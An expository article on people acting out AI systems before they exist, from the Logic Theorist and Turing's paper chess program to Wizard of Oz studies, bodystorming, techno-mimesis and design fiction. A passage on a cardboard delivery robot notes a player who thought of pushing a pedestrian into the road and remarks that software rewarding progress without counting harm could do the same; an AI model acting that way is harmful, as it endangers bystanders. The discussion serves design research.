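# People playing AI systems to find failures before the systems exist

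## What does it mean for a person to play an AI system?

Designers, researchers and policy groups sometimes act out an AI system before anyone can build it. One person may play the machine while others use it, or a group may play the companies and governments that will develop and regulate it. The organisers watch for what goes wrong while the design or policy is still easy to change.

An early case dates from January 1956. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had designed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell*, his memoir of Newell, that they had a version that worked by hand by 15 December 1955, but that no computer ran the program until the following summer. One evening in January, they ran it using people instead of a computer. Simon described this in his autobiography,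 *Models of My Life*, and the web page *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the passage.

Newell and Simon wrote the program's subroutines in English on index cards. A subroutine is a part of a program that does one job when another part calls it. Other cards held the contents of the program's memory, the axioms of logic. The two men gave the cards to Simon's wife, his three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students. When the routine one level up called for a card, the person holding it carried out its instructions or supplied its contents. The group proved the theorems Newell and Simon set.

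The players could follow their cards without understanding the proof. Simon compared them to the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem by asking questions. The evening therefore tested the written instructions, because a missing or ambiguous card would have forced the players to stop or improvise. Simon mentions no such fault, so the episode counts as more a demonstration than a hunt for failures. He still considered the computer a more important test, and in the memoir of Newell he called a running program "the moment of truth".

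Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote the rules for a chess program in 1948, when no machine could execute them. The rules gave each piece a value, from 1 for a pawn to 10 for a queen, and added or subtracted points for factors such as mobility and king safety. The program looked a few moves ahead and picked the move with the best score. In 1952 Turing worked out its moves with pencil and paper in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and the program lost in 29 moves.

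More than fifty years later, programmers at the chess software company ChessBase turned the rules into working code. Friedel and Kasparov (2017) report in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* that the program departed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places, starting with the first move. The programmers spent weeks looking for their mistake, then consulted Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess. He wrote his own version, which produced most of the same departures.

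On the first move, Turing advanced his king's pawn two squares, gave the move 4.2 points and noted that every other move scored lower. But advancing the pawn one square scores 4.4, because it loses 0.2 points for the shorter advance and gains 0.4 for the king's safety. Mathias Feist, who programmed the reconstruction, concluded that Turing never calculated that score. As a chess player, Turing knew that the king is in no danger at the start of a game, so he dismissed the move on sight. Later in the game he seems to have tired, and Champernowne suspected that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash" with the arithmetic.

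The end of the game matters most to anyone hoping to find a machine's failures this way. Turing's queen took a pawn, Glennie pinned the queen against the king, and Turing resigned. In the same position, the reconstructed program moves a rook instead. If the reconstruction is right, the mistake that lost the queen was Turing's, though a spectator in 1952 would have attributed it to the program.

The third early case is Erdmann and Neal's 1971 evaluation of a self-service machine for selling airline tickets. According to *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014), a review of such studies, a human operator handled the communication with the airline's booking system, which the machine was meant to do itself. The operator replaced one internal part of a working product, and the customer could still use the ticket machine. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology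 Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) treats the evaluation as the first use of human simulation to try out a design.

People now continue this work using four methods. One is the Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person, the wizard, produces some or all of the behaviour of a system that users believe is automatic. J. F. Kelley named the method in 1983 after the man who pretends to be a wizard from behind a screen in L. Frank Baum's novel. Researchers have used it most for systems that take speech or ordinary written language, which for decades were slow and costly to build.

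Bodystorming means working out a design by physically acting out its use, sometimes with a person playing the machine. A group planning a hospital robot might walk through a ward with one member playing the robot and discover that the robot would block the door when a bed has to pass.

Design fiction shows a possible technology in use through an invented product, story or document, such as a repair manual or a letter of complaint, to provoke questions about the technology. The writer plays the machine on paper, without having to perform, and must decide what it did and who is unhappy about it.

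An AI strategy game is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated role-playing discussion, about the development and governance of advanced AI. Players act as governments, companies and sometimes the AI, and decide what each would do as a scenario unfolds. An adjudicator decides what follows from their actions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 such events, with between 3 and 70 participants each.

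### Users, systems and institutions

People who run these exercises may want to predict how users will respond to a system, how the system will behave, or how companies and governments will act. Answering one of these questions well may not answer the others. In January 1970 IBM tested an Automatic Ticket Vendor, quite possibly the machine that Erdmann and Neal evaluated, at American Airlines' terminal in Chicago's O'Hare Airport. The test succeeded, but a recession kept the airline from adopting the technology, according to *IBM Performs the First Test of Magnetic Stripe Transaction Card Technology*. The testers could not have predicted that outcome by watching customers use the machine.

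A human performer is a good stand-in for an AI system when the question concerns users, because only what users perceive can influence what they do next. Pettersson and Wik draw on Nilsson and Siponen's distinction between implemented automaticity (whether a machine really does the work) and perceived automaticity (whether it appears to). In a 1975 study that Pettersson and Wik describe, Malhotra had people solve a management problem by typing questions in English to what they thought was a computer. He interpreted the questions and wrote the answers himself, and few participants realised it until he told them.

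Users react to a machine as capable as the person playing it. Malhotra simulated a "perfect" command of English that no computer had in 1975. Designers could learn from his results what managers would ask of such a system, but much less about how managers would cope with one that kept misunderstanding them.

The case for human players is simpler for companies and governments, because people make the real decisions there too. A minister and a player in the role of minister can both misjudge a rival, hold out for a better bargain or lose patience. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts, in which groups who acted out the parties predicted the actual decisions much more accurately than people who only tried to imagine themselves in their place. How closely a player resembles the real decision-maker depends on what the player knows about the role.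 Many players in the AI games had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but that was not true for the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI laboratory.

Human performers are weakest at imitating the system's own behaviour, because people reach answers differently from machines and so make different mistakes. A speech recogniser, for example, may confuse two phrases that any listener would tell apart, so a typist standing in for it has to make such errors deliberately and at a plausible rate. When Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and researchers who had run Wizard of Oz studies, the difficulties that came up included keeping the simulated system consistent and imitating its errors.

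Simon's family did reproduce what the Logic Theorist would do, because the whole program was written on cards in steps simple enough for a child. Turing also had complete rules, but his own judgement and fatigue still affected the game. Before training, most current AI systems have no comparable rules for a person to follow. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but the system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training then adjusts, so the player has to guess what the system would do.

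In a strategy game, the guess often comes from the person running it. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in their looser games depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world. One of those games ended in 2035, with press sources reporting that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) had arrived. Estimates of confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator had decided how the technology developed, so these figures are not evidence about real AI. The three players' actions in that world, as presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, are a kind of evidence about governments.

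People playing an AI system can still learn something limited about a future system. If a player finds a loophole in the AI's instructions, the loophole is real, but it remains unknown whether a machine would find it or how often it would use it.

### Scoring the predictions

Predictive validity is how well an exercise's results match what later happens. When the exercise produces a list of failures, two ratios measure its predictive validity. Precision is the share of listed failures that later occurred. Coverage is the share of later failures that were on the list.

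In an invented example, the participants in an exercise name 40 ways a planned system could fail. In the system's first three years of use, 20 distinct failures occur, eight of which the participants had named.

Precision = 8 ÷ 40 = 20%

Coverage = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

Thirty-two of the warnings did not come true, and 12 failures occurred that no one had predicted. Neither precision nor coverage means much alone. A group that listed every mishap it could think of would raise its coverage but lower its precision towards zero, while a group that named a single near-certainty could reach 100% precision with 5% coverage. Vague wording inflates both, since "the system gives wrong answers" will match something in any product's history. A fair test therefore needs a list written in advance, a date on which to count, and a judge who decides what matches without knowing which answer would make the method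 look better.

Playing a system also needs to be compared with another way of finding failures. *Error analysis of ticket vending machines* used inspection on the same kind of product as the 1971 study, though the machines were already in service. Researchers briefly inspected three ticket machines at London stations, predicted the errors people would make, and then observed the machines in use in two periods five years apart. Without anyone playing a machine, the error categories from the inspection were enough to explain most of the differences between machines and between periods, although some errors remained unattributed. If a desk inspection of the invented system had also found seven of the eight failures, the acting would have found only one that inspection missed.

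Warnings can be worth checking even at a precision of 20%. If checking one warning takes an engineer a day and catching a real failure early saves twenty days of repairs, checking all 40 warnings takes 40 days and catches eight real failures, which saves 160. In general, checking is worthwhile when precision multiplied by the time saved by catching a real failure exceeds the time one check takes. At 20%, catching a real failure must therefore save more than five times as long as a check takes. The calculation changes if responding to a warning involves more than a quick check. Searching a log for a fault takes little effort, but cancelling a product because of a warning with a one-in-five chance of being right may be expensive.

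Some designers accept false alarms deliberately. Avin and colleagues value role-play for bringing up unlikely, high-impact events, and they suggest that about one in ten of a player's actions be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening. Most of these actions will never have a real-world counterpart, but marking each one as an error would ignore that players took them to explore unlikely events.

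A more awkward problem is that good warnings score worse when developers act on them. Suppose the developers in the invented example read the list of 40 and changed the design, preventing ten of the named failures. The simple count includes those ten among the 32 false alarms. Without the exercise, 30 failures would have occurred, 18 of them on the list, so precision would have been 45% and coverage 60%.

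This is harder to correct for than to notice, because when a predicted failure doesn't happen, anyone can claim that the warning prevented it. The claim is credible when the developers recorded what they changed and why, and when the failure appears somewhere the change did not reach, such as an earlier version of the system or a competitor's product.

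## How does a Wizard of Oz study find failures?

Some failures in a Wizard of Oz study appear when a user asks for something the designers didn't plan for. Others appear later, as programmers gradually replace the wizard's work with code and the code fails on input that the wizard understood easily.

*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes the whole process of developing CAL, a calendar program that let business people with little or no computer experience manage their appointments by typing ordinary English.

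### From a specification to a working program

To imitate a system, the wizard often needs a more precise specification than the programmers do, according to *Design by simulation* (1997), part of a handbook on spoken language systems. If the future system will misrecognize one word in twenty, for example, the wizard has to know which words it will get wrong and what it will substitute for them. Developers seldom know this in advance, and they may be running the study partly to find out. The handbook therefore recommends working in rounds. The wizard starts with few restrictions, and the designers use the recorded conversations to write stricter rules for the next round.

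Kelley found a failure in the design before simulating anything, by interviewing 23 professionals about how they kept their calendars. They found it unacceptable to have to give an ending time for every appointment, however tentative, and some refused to think about ending times until the appointment was near. The requirement had seemed reasonable from a programmer's point of view.

He then wrote the functions that stored and retrieved appointments, and for the first run he interpreted all the participants' messages himself. Participants typed in one room while he sat in another, and every message passed through his workspace. A second screen copied their keystrokes, so he could start preparing an answer before they had finished typing. That screen also let him secretly unlock a participant's keyboard when it froze.

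Later wizards have often worked from a control panel of prepared responses. Pettersson and Wik describe one that Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg used in the early 1990s. Its menus assembled the wizard's sentences, which prevented spelling and grammar mistakes. A good panel also saves time. Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners, and the problem they named most often was delays caused by the wizard, which nine of them mentioned.

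Designers have to plan the timing of answers as well as their wording, or they can't tell whether the wizard or the design is slow. Ten of the 15 people who used CAL while Kelley was still stepping in called it too slow, and his interventions had lengthened the wait. But three of the six people who later used the program without him also called it too slow, though it answered within a few seconds, so he can't have caused their complaints.

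The briefing should give users a task without telling them how to phrase their requests. *Design by simulation* suggests telling a participant that Aunt Matilda is flying into London from Hong Kong this evening, and letting them work out what to ask. Kelley had people enter at least ten of their own appointments, then told them about changes over an intercom, such as a colleague wanting to move a meeting. He gave them only a two-page overview because he feared they would pick up his wording.

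The way designers describe a system can change how people judge it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people planned a holiday with a wizard-run chatbot after reading a short description that compared it to a figure such as a toddler or a shrewd executive. The wizards did not know which description each person had read. People led to expect low competence found the chatbot more usable and were more willing to adopt it than people led to expect high competence. A team that introduces its prototype as brilliant may therefore collect complaints caused by the introduction rather than by the prototype's behavior.

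The study also needs a full log, because users don't report every failure. Three of Kelley's participants who ran into software problems assumed at first that they had typed something wrong. Kelley instead counted every breakdown as a failure of the program or its designer. When people typed times with a semicolon instead of a colon, which saved them pressing the Shift key, he made the program accept semicolons.

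Kelley used the messages from the first run to write a simple language processor, then brought in the 15 participants and intervened only when it made a mistake. After each session he extended the program and its dictionary. He also reran difficult messages from earlier sessions to check that the changes had not broken anything. The first participant used 55 different words, all new to the dictionary, and the second used 40, of which 22 were new. After ten sessions the dictionary had almost stopped growing. By the fifteenth he rarely intervened, and then he withdrew.

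Six new people tested the finished program and stored 87 appointments in total. CAL recorded three of these wrongly, all because one person typed times such as "630" without a colon, which made it 97% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 86% if we also count as failures two errors that users spotted and corrected, two appointments that CAL gave up on, and five that it got right only after asking for clarification.

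One failure in the final test came from a date range in the form "July 15 to 29", which none of the 15 earlier participants had typed and Kelley had not thought of. CAL also failed when someone left out the space after "Jul" and typed a lower-case L for the 1 in the date, a habit from typewriters that had no 1 key. CAL could usually handle either quirk, but not both together. A wizard would have read the date correctly and might never have noticed the problem.

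### The listening typewriter

Kelley's study ended with a program, but in 1983 Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, also at IBM, used a wizard to find out whether a machine that no one could yet build would be worth having. Their "listening typewriter" would turn dictation into text, and they wanted to know how much imperfection people would tolerate. As Pettersson and Wik describe the set-up, participants spoke into a microphone while a typist in the next room typed what they said. The computer replaced every word outside a fixed vocabulary with a row of Xs and showed the result on the participant's screen, so the typist did not have to pretend to misunderstand anything.

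Gould and his colleagues concluded that people would probably compose letters with such a machine at least as efficiently as by traditional methods. But the typist had also unintentionally limited the simulation's speed. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987), in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines*, pointed out that a good typist types 60 to 70 words a minute, whereas people speak freely at 150 to 200. They replaced the typist with an operator trained on a shorthand machine, and a computer turned the shorthand into ordinary text almost at once.

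Murray, Arnott and colleagues used this faster wizard to repeat part of the IBM experiment (*Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, 1990). Their participants did worse than Gould's, composing only 7.9 words a minute, and 38% of the words they spoke reached the final document. They rated the system worse than writing by hand. In a second experiment, people told to ignore errors reached 10.9 words a minute by voice, compared with 17.9 by hand.

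Murray and colleagues suspected that the editing commands were slowing people down. Correcting text by voice was so awkward that participants had dictated one or two words at a time to avoid going back. In a later test with six people, pointing at a touch screen instead of steering the cursor by voice raised the average speed from 5.1 to 7.9 words a minute. The faster wizard had therefore revealed a failure that better speech recognition would not fix.

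The replication does not show how much the typist's speed affected Gould's results. Its participants were students rather than office workers, and its first experiments allowed only editing as basic as Gould's. But it suggests that his favourable conclusion depended on who was dictating and under what conditions.

### Limiting what the wizard perceives

Restricting the wizard's answers isn't enough to make a simulation realistic. Suppose a wizard for a railway information line may choose only from a list of 30 prepared replies. A caller mumbles, changes her mind halfway through and names a station that the planned system wouldn't recognize. The wizard still understands her and picks the right reply. The recording shows a successful call, although the real system would have failed. As with Malhotra's "perfect" English system, the designers also miss how callers would cope with being misunderstood.

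Wizards find it very hard to limit their own understanding. To imitate a recogniser that gets 95% of words right, they would have to fail at random on 5% of the words they hear clearly, which *Design by simulation* calls "an almost impossible task". The handbook suggests setting a limit on how often the wizard may understand too much, and discarding conversations that exceed it. If someone can type the user's words fast enough, software can add the errors instead.

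In *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel*, Williams and Young (2004) simulated a speech recogniser in conversations about hotels and sights in an invented town. A hidden typist transcribed what the user said. Software then altered the text, using one model of which speech sounds a recogniser confuses and another of which words tend to follow each other. The wizard saw only the altered text and answered by voice, which the user heard directly. The user and the wizard both believed that a real speech recogniser was at work.

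They collected 144 conversations at four error levels. 83% of the conversations finished within the time limit when there were no errors, and also when the software got about a third of the words wrong. That fell to 77% at an error rate of 46%, and to 42% at 63%. The wizards coped with a lot of garbled text by working out what a tourist was likely to ask next. So even a wizard with restricted perception may outperform the planned system if that system has less common sense.

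The most useful finding was that users rarely reacted when the wizard misunderstood them without noticing. At the highest error level, these unnoticed misunderstandings made up 30% of the wizard's turns. Users objected or showed confusion after at most about one in five of them, and usually just asked for something else. Designers therefore can't count on users to point out most misunderstandings. Questionnaires would not have revealed the problem either, because users couldn't check the answers, and their satisfaction depended more on whether they thought they had completed the task than on whether they had.

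The error level also affected which remedy worked. At the 46% level, when wizards knew they had not understood the user, asking another question about the task restored full understanding more often than direct repairs such as asking the user to repeat. At 63%, task questions led to more misunderstandings that no one noticed. Neither result would have been likely if the wizards had heard the users' real voices.

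Few robot researchers have taken this precaution. Riek (2012) reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments published in the main outlets for human-robot interaction research between 2001 and 2011. Researchers constrained what the wizard could produce in 90.7% of them, but constrained what the wizard could recognise in only 11%. Only two of the 54 (3.7%) reported measuring wizard error, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Some teams may have taken these steps without reporting them, but a reader of most of these papers can't tell whether the robot seemed competent because of its design or because a person was watching and listening for it.

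Even with tighter limits on the wizard, a study would miss some failures. In *The Oz of Wizard*, Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009) classify robot studies by which parts are real and which are simulated. When a wizard supplies the robot's behaviour, researchers can only estimate how the complete system would perform. As one contrast, they cite a real home robot that failed in roughly 20 of 220 attempts to move a mug to the dishwasher. If a wizard had been guiding the arm, the count would have measured the wizard's skill.

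### Deceiving the user

Most of these studies depend on lying to participants, or at least on withholding something from them. Kelley told participants that he would be watching the printout from the next room, but not that he might be writing the answers. The usual defence is that the deception is mild, brief and explained afterwards. Dahlbäck and his colleagues reported that none of their participants became angry when they learned the truth. That is some reassurance for studies in which people type questions into a database, but someone who has confided in what seemed to be a machine might react differently.

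Maure and Bruno (2025) note in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* that critics object both to deceiving the user and to requiring the wizard to deceive. The wizards in Williams and Young's study were themselves misled into thinking that the errors on their screens came from a real recogniser.

Researchers usually interview participants to find out whether they believed the illusion. Kelley interviewed his after their sessions and reported that none had seriously doubted they were dealing with a computer alone, even when he made spelling mistakes. Interviews have to take place before researchers reveal the operator, and they should start with open questions, because "Did you suspect a person?" is a leading question. Researchers can also check the logs for signs of suspicion, such as a user making jokes to the operator or testing whether anyone is there.

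Murray and colleagues tested whether the deception made a difference. In their first experiment, they told half the participants about the shorthand operator and let the other half believe they were using a machine. Those who knew rated the system higher and were more impressed by it, perhaps because they made allowances for a human being. A few participants who suspect a human without the researchers noticing could therefore distort a study's ratings.

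Telling users that a person is playing the system may distort studies of how people talk to a machine less. Pettersson and Wik describe a 1993 study by Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander of Turvy, a simulated assistant that users taught to carry out repetitive computer tasks. The users knew that a person was playing Turvy, but they still spoke to it more curtly than to the researcher running the session, and referred to Turvy and its wizard as separate beings. A team that only needs to learn what commands people would use may not have to deceive anyone.

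### Wizards who stay

In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues used wizards to test an assistant for people who already work with AI. They asked 20 mechanical engineers to design an engine bracket with software that generates parts once the designer has specified the loads, materials and areas to keep clear. Beginners often specify the problem badly. Some participants worked alone, while others heard a voice that prompted them to think through what they were doing.

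Either a researcher or an invited expert played the voice assistant. One version of the assistant could respond only with questions. Another suggested strategies and asked for sketches, and the experts could help however they liked. Participants with an assistant produced more feasible designs than those without. But questions alone helped less once a designer had settled on a wrong assumption, and the help sometimes led designers to rely on the assistant too much. A developer would want to know about both failures before building the assistant.

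The wizards in this study decided when to speak. A program would need a rule for when to interrupt a designer, and that rule may be harder to write than the questions. The benefit that Gmeiner and colleagues measured came partly from the wizards' timing, so a program might not fully reproduce it unless someone derives such a rule from the recordings.

Kelley's method was not complete until the developer had replaced everything the wizard did with software. Each replacement was also a test, since the system should work as well after the change as before. In *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, Thill (2026) argues that social robot researchers now habitually skip this work, using wizards to study abilities no one knows how to build, such as working out what another person believes, and leaving others to build them. Only 24.1% of the studies Riek reviewed reported using the method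 iteratively, which suggests that the habit is old.

Maure and Bruno reviewed 70 studies from 2019 to 2023 and saw a move towards more autonomous robots. This is weak evidence against Thill because they searched for papers that mentioned machine learning or artificial intelligence, which favoured robots with some automation.

Thill's exception is a proposal by Tom Williams and colleagues to use language models as "Scarecrows". When developers don't yet know how to build one of a robot's functions, a language model performs that function until they can replace the model. Thill points out that this is Kelley's procedure with a language model instead of a person, so the robot can run without an operator while the developers replace the model one function at a time.

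A language model can also replace the human wizard entirely in a text conversation. It follows a written brief, answers quickly and doesn't get tired, which removes some of the practical problems that Schlögl's interviewees described. The problem of perception remains, because a capable model may understand far more than the planned system will. If the product will run on a similar model, however, the wizard model is closer to a first version than to a simulation, and its mistakes are evidence about the product.

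Replacing the wizard piece by piece also has a drawback. Pettersson and Wik cite a warning from Serrano and Nigay about systems that people can operate in several ways, such as by speech and gesture. If one of these works smoothly and another is still rough, users will favour the smooth one, and the designers will learn little about how people use them together. Having a wizard continue to simulate the weaker component can make the test fairer.

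Researchers and designers may also have good reasons never to replace the wizard. A prototype exists partly so that designers can abandon an idea before putting much work into it. If every study had to end in working code, they would have to build things that users had just shown they didn't want. Some researchers are studying people rather than developing a product. Khadpe and colleagues needed wizards so that they could vary the description of the chatbot without the quirks of any particular AI system affecting the result. Eight of the practitioners whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed used wizards to collect data, which can be used to train a system quite different from the simulated one.

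Sometimes a human operator belongs in the finished product. Maure and Bruno mention tasks where a robot could endanger people, or where someone must be clearly accountable for what it does. In such cases, restricting the operator to what a machine could perceive would make the test less realistic. The limits should match the operator's real working conditions, including the camera view, the connection delay and the number of robots one person must watch.

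Thill's objection is strongest when a study's conclusion depends on an ability that only the wizard has. If people enjoy talking to a robot because a hidden person understands their feelings, the researchers have learned something about conversation, but not yet whether people would enjoy talking to any robot that someone could build. To find out, they would have to compare the wizard's version with a working system.

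## What do bodystorming and design fiction reveal?

In bodystorming, everyone in the room knows who is playing the machine, whereas a Wizard of Oz study deceives the user. The players can stop, swap parts and run the scene again. A team can do it very early, when it has only a rough idea of where the system will stand and what it will do. But the person playing the user may treat the machine more patiently than a stranger would, because they know a colleague is playing it.

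Oulasvirta, Kurvinen and Kankainen (2003), in *Understanding contexts by being there*, reported that their bodystorming sessions were memorable and inspiring. They thought the method worked best for activities that designers can access but don't know well, such as work on a hospital ward. But they did not show that bodystorming produces more or better ideas than brainstorming around a table. They would have needed to give the same brief to groups using each method and have someone judge the ideas without knowing which method produced them.

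### Acting instead of talking

Sih (2023) describes a health-care provider whose managers imagined a roaming receptionist with a tablet greeting patients as they arrived, so they left no space for a queue at the entrance to their new buildings. The project team first watched how patients checked in at the time, then bodystormed the new arrangement with a few props. Finally, the team refitted a working clinic to match the future buildings and coached its staff in the new routine.

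Acting out a plan can expose gaps that a team missed when the plan sounded complete in a meeting. For example, if the plan is for a receptionist to come to the patient, and one person holds the tablet while five others come through the door together, the team has to decide where four of them will wait.

Distance and timing are also hard to settle by discussion. *Safe Spot* (2024) describes a two-hour session in which a research team acted out how a four-legged robot with an arm might behave in a dominant or a submissive way. Drawing on video of the session, they recommended that the robot hold a steady speed and direction, keep its gaze on the person, slow down at close range and avoid sudden changes of posture.

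Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch (2024), in *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration*, used bodystorming to study how a delivery robot stuck on the street might get help from a stranger. They took the robot's difficulties from an earlier study of 177 TikTok videos of people meeting real delivery robots. In one scene, the robot needed a push; in another, it couldn't press the button at a crossing; and in the third, something blocked its path.

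Seventeen people took part, most of them researchers or students in design, robotics or urbanism. The robot was a cardboard box on a dolly, with walls of one-way film so that the person playing it could see out without being seen. The robot player could roll, turn and wave a pole like the flagpole on a real delivery robot, but wasn't allowed to speak. They had secret written instructions to get help. The pedestrian knew only that they were walking to the supermarket and would come across a delivery robot.

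Players usually began by rattling the pole to get attention. A few chased, blocked or touched pedestrians who ignored them. One man rubbed his box against a pedestrian, who found the robot "creepy" and wanted to get away. The player later admitted that he had thought about pushing the pedestrian onto the road.

The pedestrian's alarm is useful evidence, because an insistent box would probably alarm people about as much whether a person or software was steering it. The urge to push him is weaker evidence about robots, since it came from a frustrated person. A real robot would push people only if its software favoured doing so, for example by rewarding progress without counting harm. The designers could still check the software for that.

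The scenes also revealed misunderstandings. Yu and colleagues write that pedestrians understood the request in every session, but one participant said he hadn't realised the robot was asking for help because he assumed it could do everything itself. Seven participants hesitated because they felt they lacked the expertise, and one worried that the robot might explode. Repeated, regular movements made the request clearer to eight participants, while movements without a pattern sometimes looked like a malfunction. Participants used "needy" 15 times to describe the robot they had met and "confident" 12 times to describe how such a robot should seem.

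Pedestrians helped in seven of the nine enactments, but four said they might not help in real life, so this result is weak evidence of how often a real robot would get help. Yu and colleagues recommend testing their ideas further with Wizard of Oz studies or virtual reality.

Players can also act out software that has no body. *Empathizing with Robots* (Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl, 2023) describes a workshop whose participants invented an AI adviser for business negotiations, called Two Bugs for One's Ears. One bug advised on finances and the other on social matters. Two participants played the bugs, connected by ropes to the person they were advising.

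The advice was often helpful, but the bugs contradicted each other. One urged the user not to be cheaper than the competition, while the other complained that the user wasn't grateful enough. Afterwards, still in character, one bug suggested that they agree before talking to the user, and the other wanted one of them to be the boss.

The participants had designed two advisers without deciding which should speak first or whose advice should prevail. That gap is in the design, so it would cause trouble for programs as well as actors. Two programs could still talk at once, even if they didn't compete for authority.

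Some designers model the machine on the performance. In *ProjecTA* (2026), experts from a university makerspace, a shared workshop with tools and machines, spent 35 minutes taking turns playing a robot teaching assistant. They went from device to device, explaining each as they thought a robot should explain it to beginners. The researchers later used video of these performances to create the robot's gestures.

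*Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) recommends this use of role-play as a blueprint, especially when designers don't know the job the robot is meant to do. As with an unrestricted wizard, the risk is that the design comes to depend on a human ability, such as noticing when a beginner looks lost.

### Wearing a robot's limits

Techno-mimesis deals with this by making the performer less capable. Dörrenbächer, Löffler and Hassenzahl (2020), in *Becoming a Robot*, developed it in a series of workshops where robot designers wore "prostheses" that gave them something like the robot's senses and movement. The aim was for designers to stop treating a social robot as an imitation person and look instead for "superpowers", abilities such as endless patience that a robot has because it is a machine.

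The devices were simple, and many were cardboard. They included glasses that narrowed the wearer's vision and headphones that shut out sound. A developer of a supermarket robot tied one arm behind his back because the robot would have only one gripper. He wore glasses on the back of his head to represent a 360-degree view, carried a tablet on his back for communicating with customers, and sat on a board with wheels. Another developer played a cleaning robot for train stations, using a mock laser sensor to detect obstacles.

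Each team chose a scene from its own plans and decided on the time, the place, the robot's task and the human roles. After several enactments, the organisers asked the person playing the robot when being a robot had felt like an advantage and when they would rather have been human. They asked the other players when they had preferred dealing with a robot and when they would have preferred a person.

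One designer playing a cleaning robot said the exercise helped her understand how far the robot should stay from people. Another noticed how long people took to move when he spoke to them as a person would. He thought driving towards them would have been faster, and said he would not have realised this in a discussion, without having to sit and wait. He also thought about the robot as a whole, whereas he usually dealt with one technical problem and one sensor at a time.

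His idea shows why a team also needs to hear from the people outside the box. Driving at people may clear a path, but five of Yu's participants moved away from or avoided a robot that approached them for help, and some worried about their safety. In a busy station, a robot that drove at people might save time but frighten passengers.

Players still felt pushed around, ashamed or exposed while wearing a device, and Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl treat these feelings as useful. A designer who feels insulted, and then remembers that the robot wouldn't, may ask whether people need to be polite to it. The method uses such differences between person and machine to correct the tendency to think of the robot as humanlike, but it works only for differences the player notices.

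Designers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a difference between robots and people. *Performative Approaches for Robot Design* (Dörrenbächer, Hassenzahl and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a cleaning robot with only a distance sensor might be unable to discriminate, because it can't tell people's sex, age or heritage. But a robot can treat old people worse without detecting their age. If it gives everyone three seconds to step aside, it will bump into those who need five. Someone would have to play a slow passenger to find that failure.

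The evidence for techno-mimesis is thin. Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl describe its use in three robot projects and quote individual designers, but don't say how many people took part or whether any robot changed as a result. The method's inventors ran the workshops, and no comparison group discussed the same robots without acting them out. The designers' remarks show that acting can prompt useful observations, but not how often it does or whether an engineer with a floor plan and a stopwatch would have made the same ones.

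Performers can imitate a machine more closely when it already exists. The sociologist Janet Vertesi, whose work Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl describe, watched members of NASA's Mars rover team use their bodies to work out how a rover would move. A signal takes about seven to twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the team had to plan the rover's movements in advance. They knew the rover they were imitating, whereas a designer with cardboard glasses has to guess what future sensors will detect.

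In *What Is It Like to Be a Bot?*, Thellman, Lundberg and colleagues replaced the cardboard with a real robot's camera. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from just above the robot's eyes, and the robot copied the operator's head and arm movements. Most of the four people in the first test noticed the robot's arms lagging behind their own, and some found the field of view too narrow. These limits came from the equipment rather than from anyone's imagination. But the robot had nobody to interact with, so the test could not show how its delays would affect another person.

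### Inventing the paperwork

Unlike a performance, design fiction can cover events that would take months or years. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling had used the term by 2005, and it spread among designers after he and the designer Julian Bleecker each published an essay on it in 2009. Bleecker proposed that designers make objects as props for stories about a possible world. Films do something similar when their characters use an invented device as though it were ordinary. The film scholar David Kirby called such devices diegetic prototypes, meaning prototypes that exist inside a story.

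Writing an invented document makes people supply details that a list of risks can leave out. Someone writing an advert has to promise something to a particular buyer. Someone writing a manual has to decide how the product fails, what the owner should do then and who can fix it. Someone writing a news report needs a date, a person who was harmed and a company spokesperson's defence.

Dörrenbächer and colleagues use invented product flyers set in a fictional world where the advertised robots are already common. Participants read a flyer, imagine people whose lives the robot might affect, and argue from their points of view. In one example, an opponent of shopping robots complains that they waste resources and reduce human contact, while a customer praises the robots for having more time than the staff. This conflict would exist even if the robots worked perfectly, so technical tests would probably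 miss it.

Fiction and performance also combine easily. The plan for *Techno-Mimesis* (2019), a two-hour Nexus Experiments workshop in Freiburg, was for small groups to invent an AI system, such as a rehabilitation robot, and then use cardboard and cables to turn one member into it.

Here is an invented example for an AI assistant. A company plans a product called Hearth, which will read a household's email, pay its bills and cancel subscriptions that nobody uses. Before anyone builds it, a designer writes a page for its help centre:

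> Why did Hearth cancel a service I still need?
>
> Hearth ends any subscription that shows no activity for 90 days. Some services, such as emergency pendants and smoke-alarm monitoring, show no activity unless something goes wrong. Adding these services to your Keep list protects them. If the account holder is in hospital, a relative can ask us to restore a service by sending proof of the relationship. This can take five working days.

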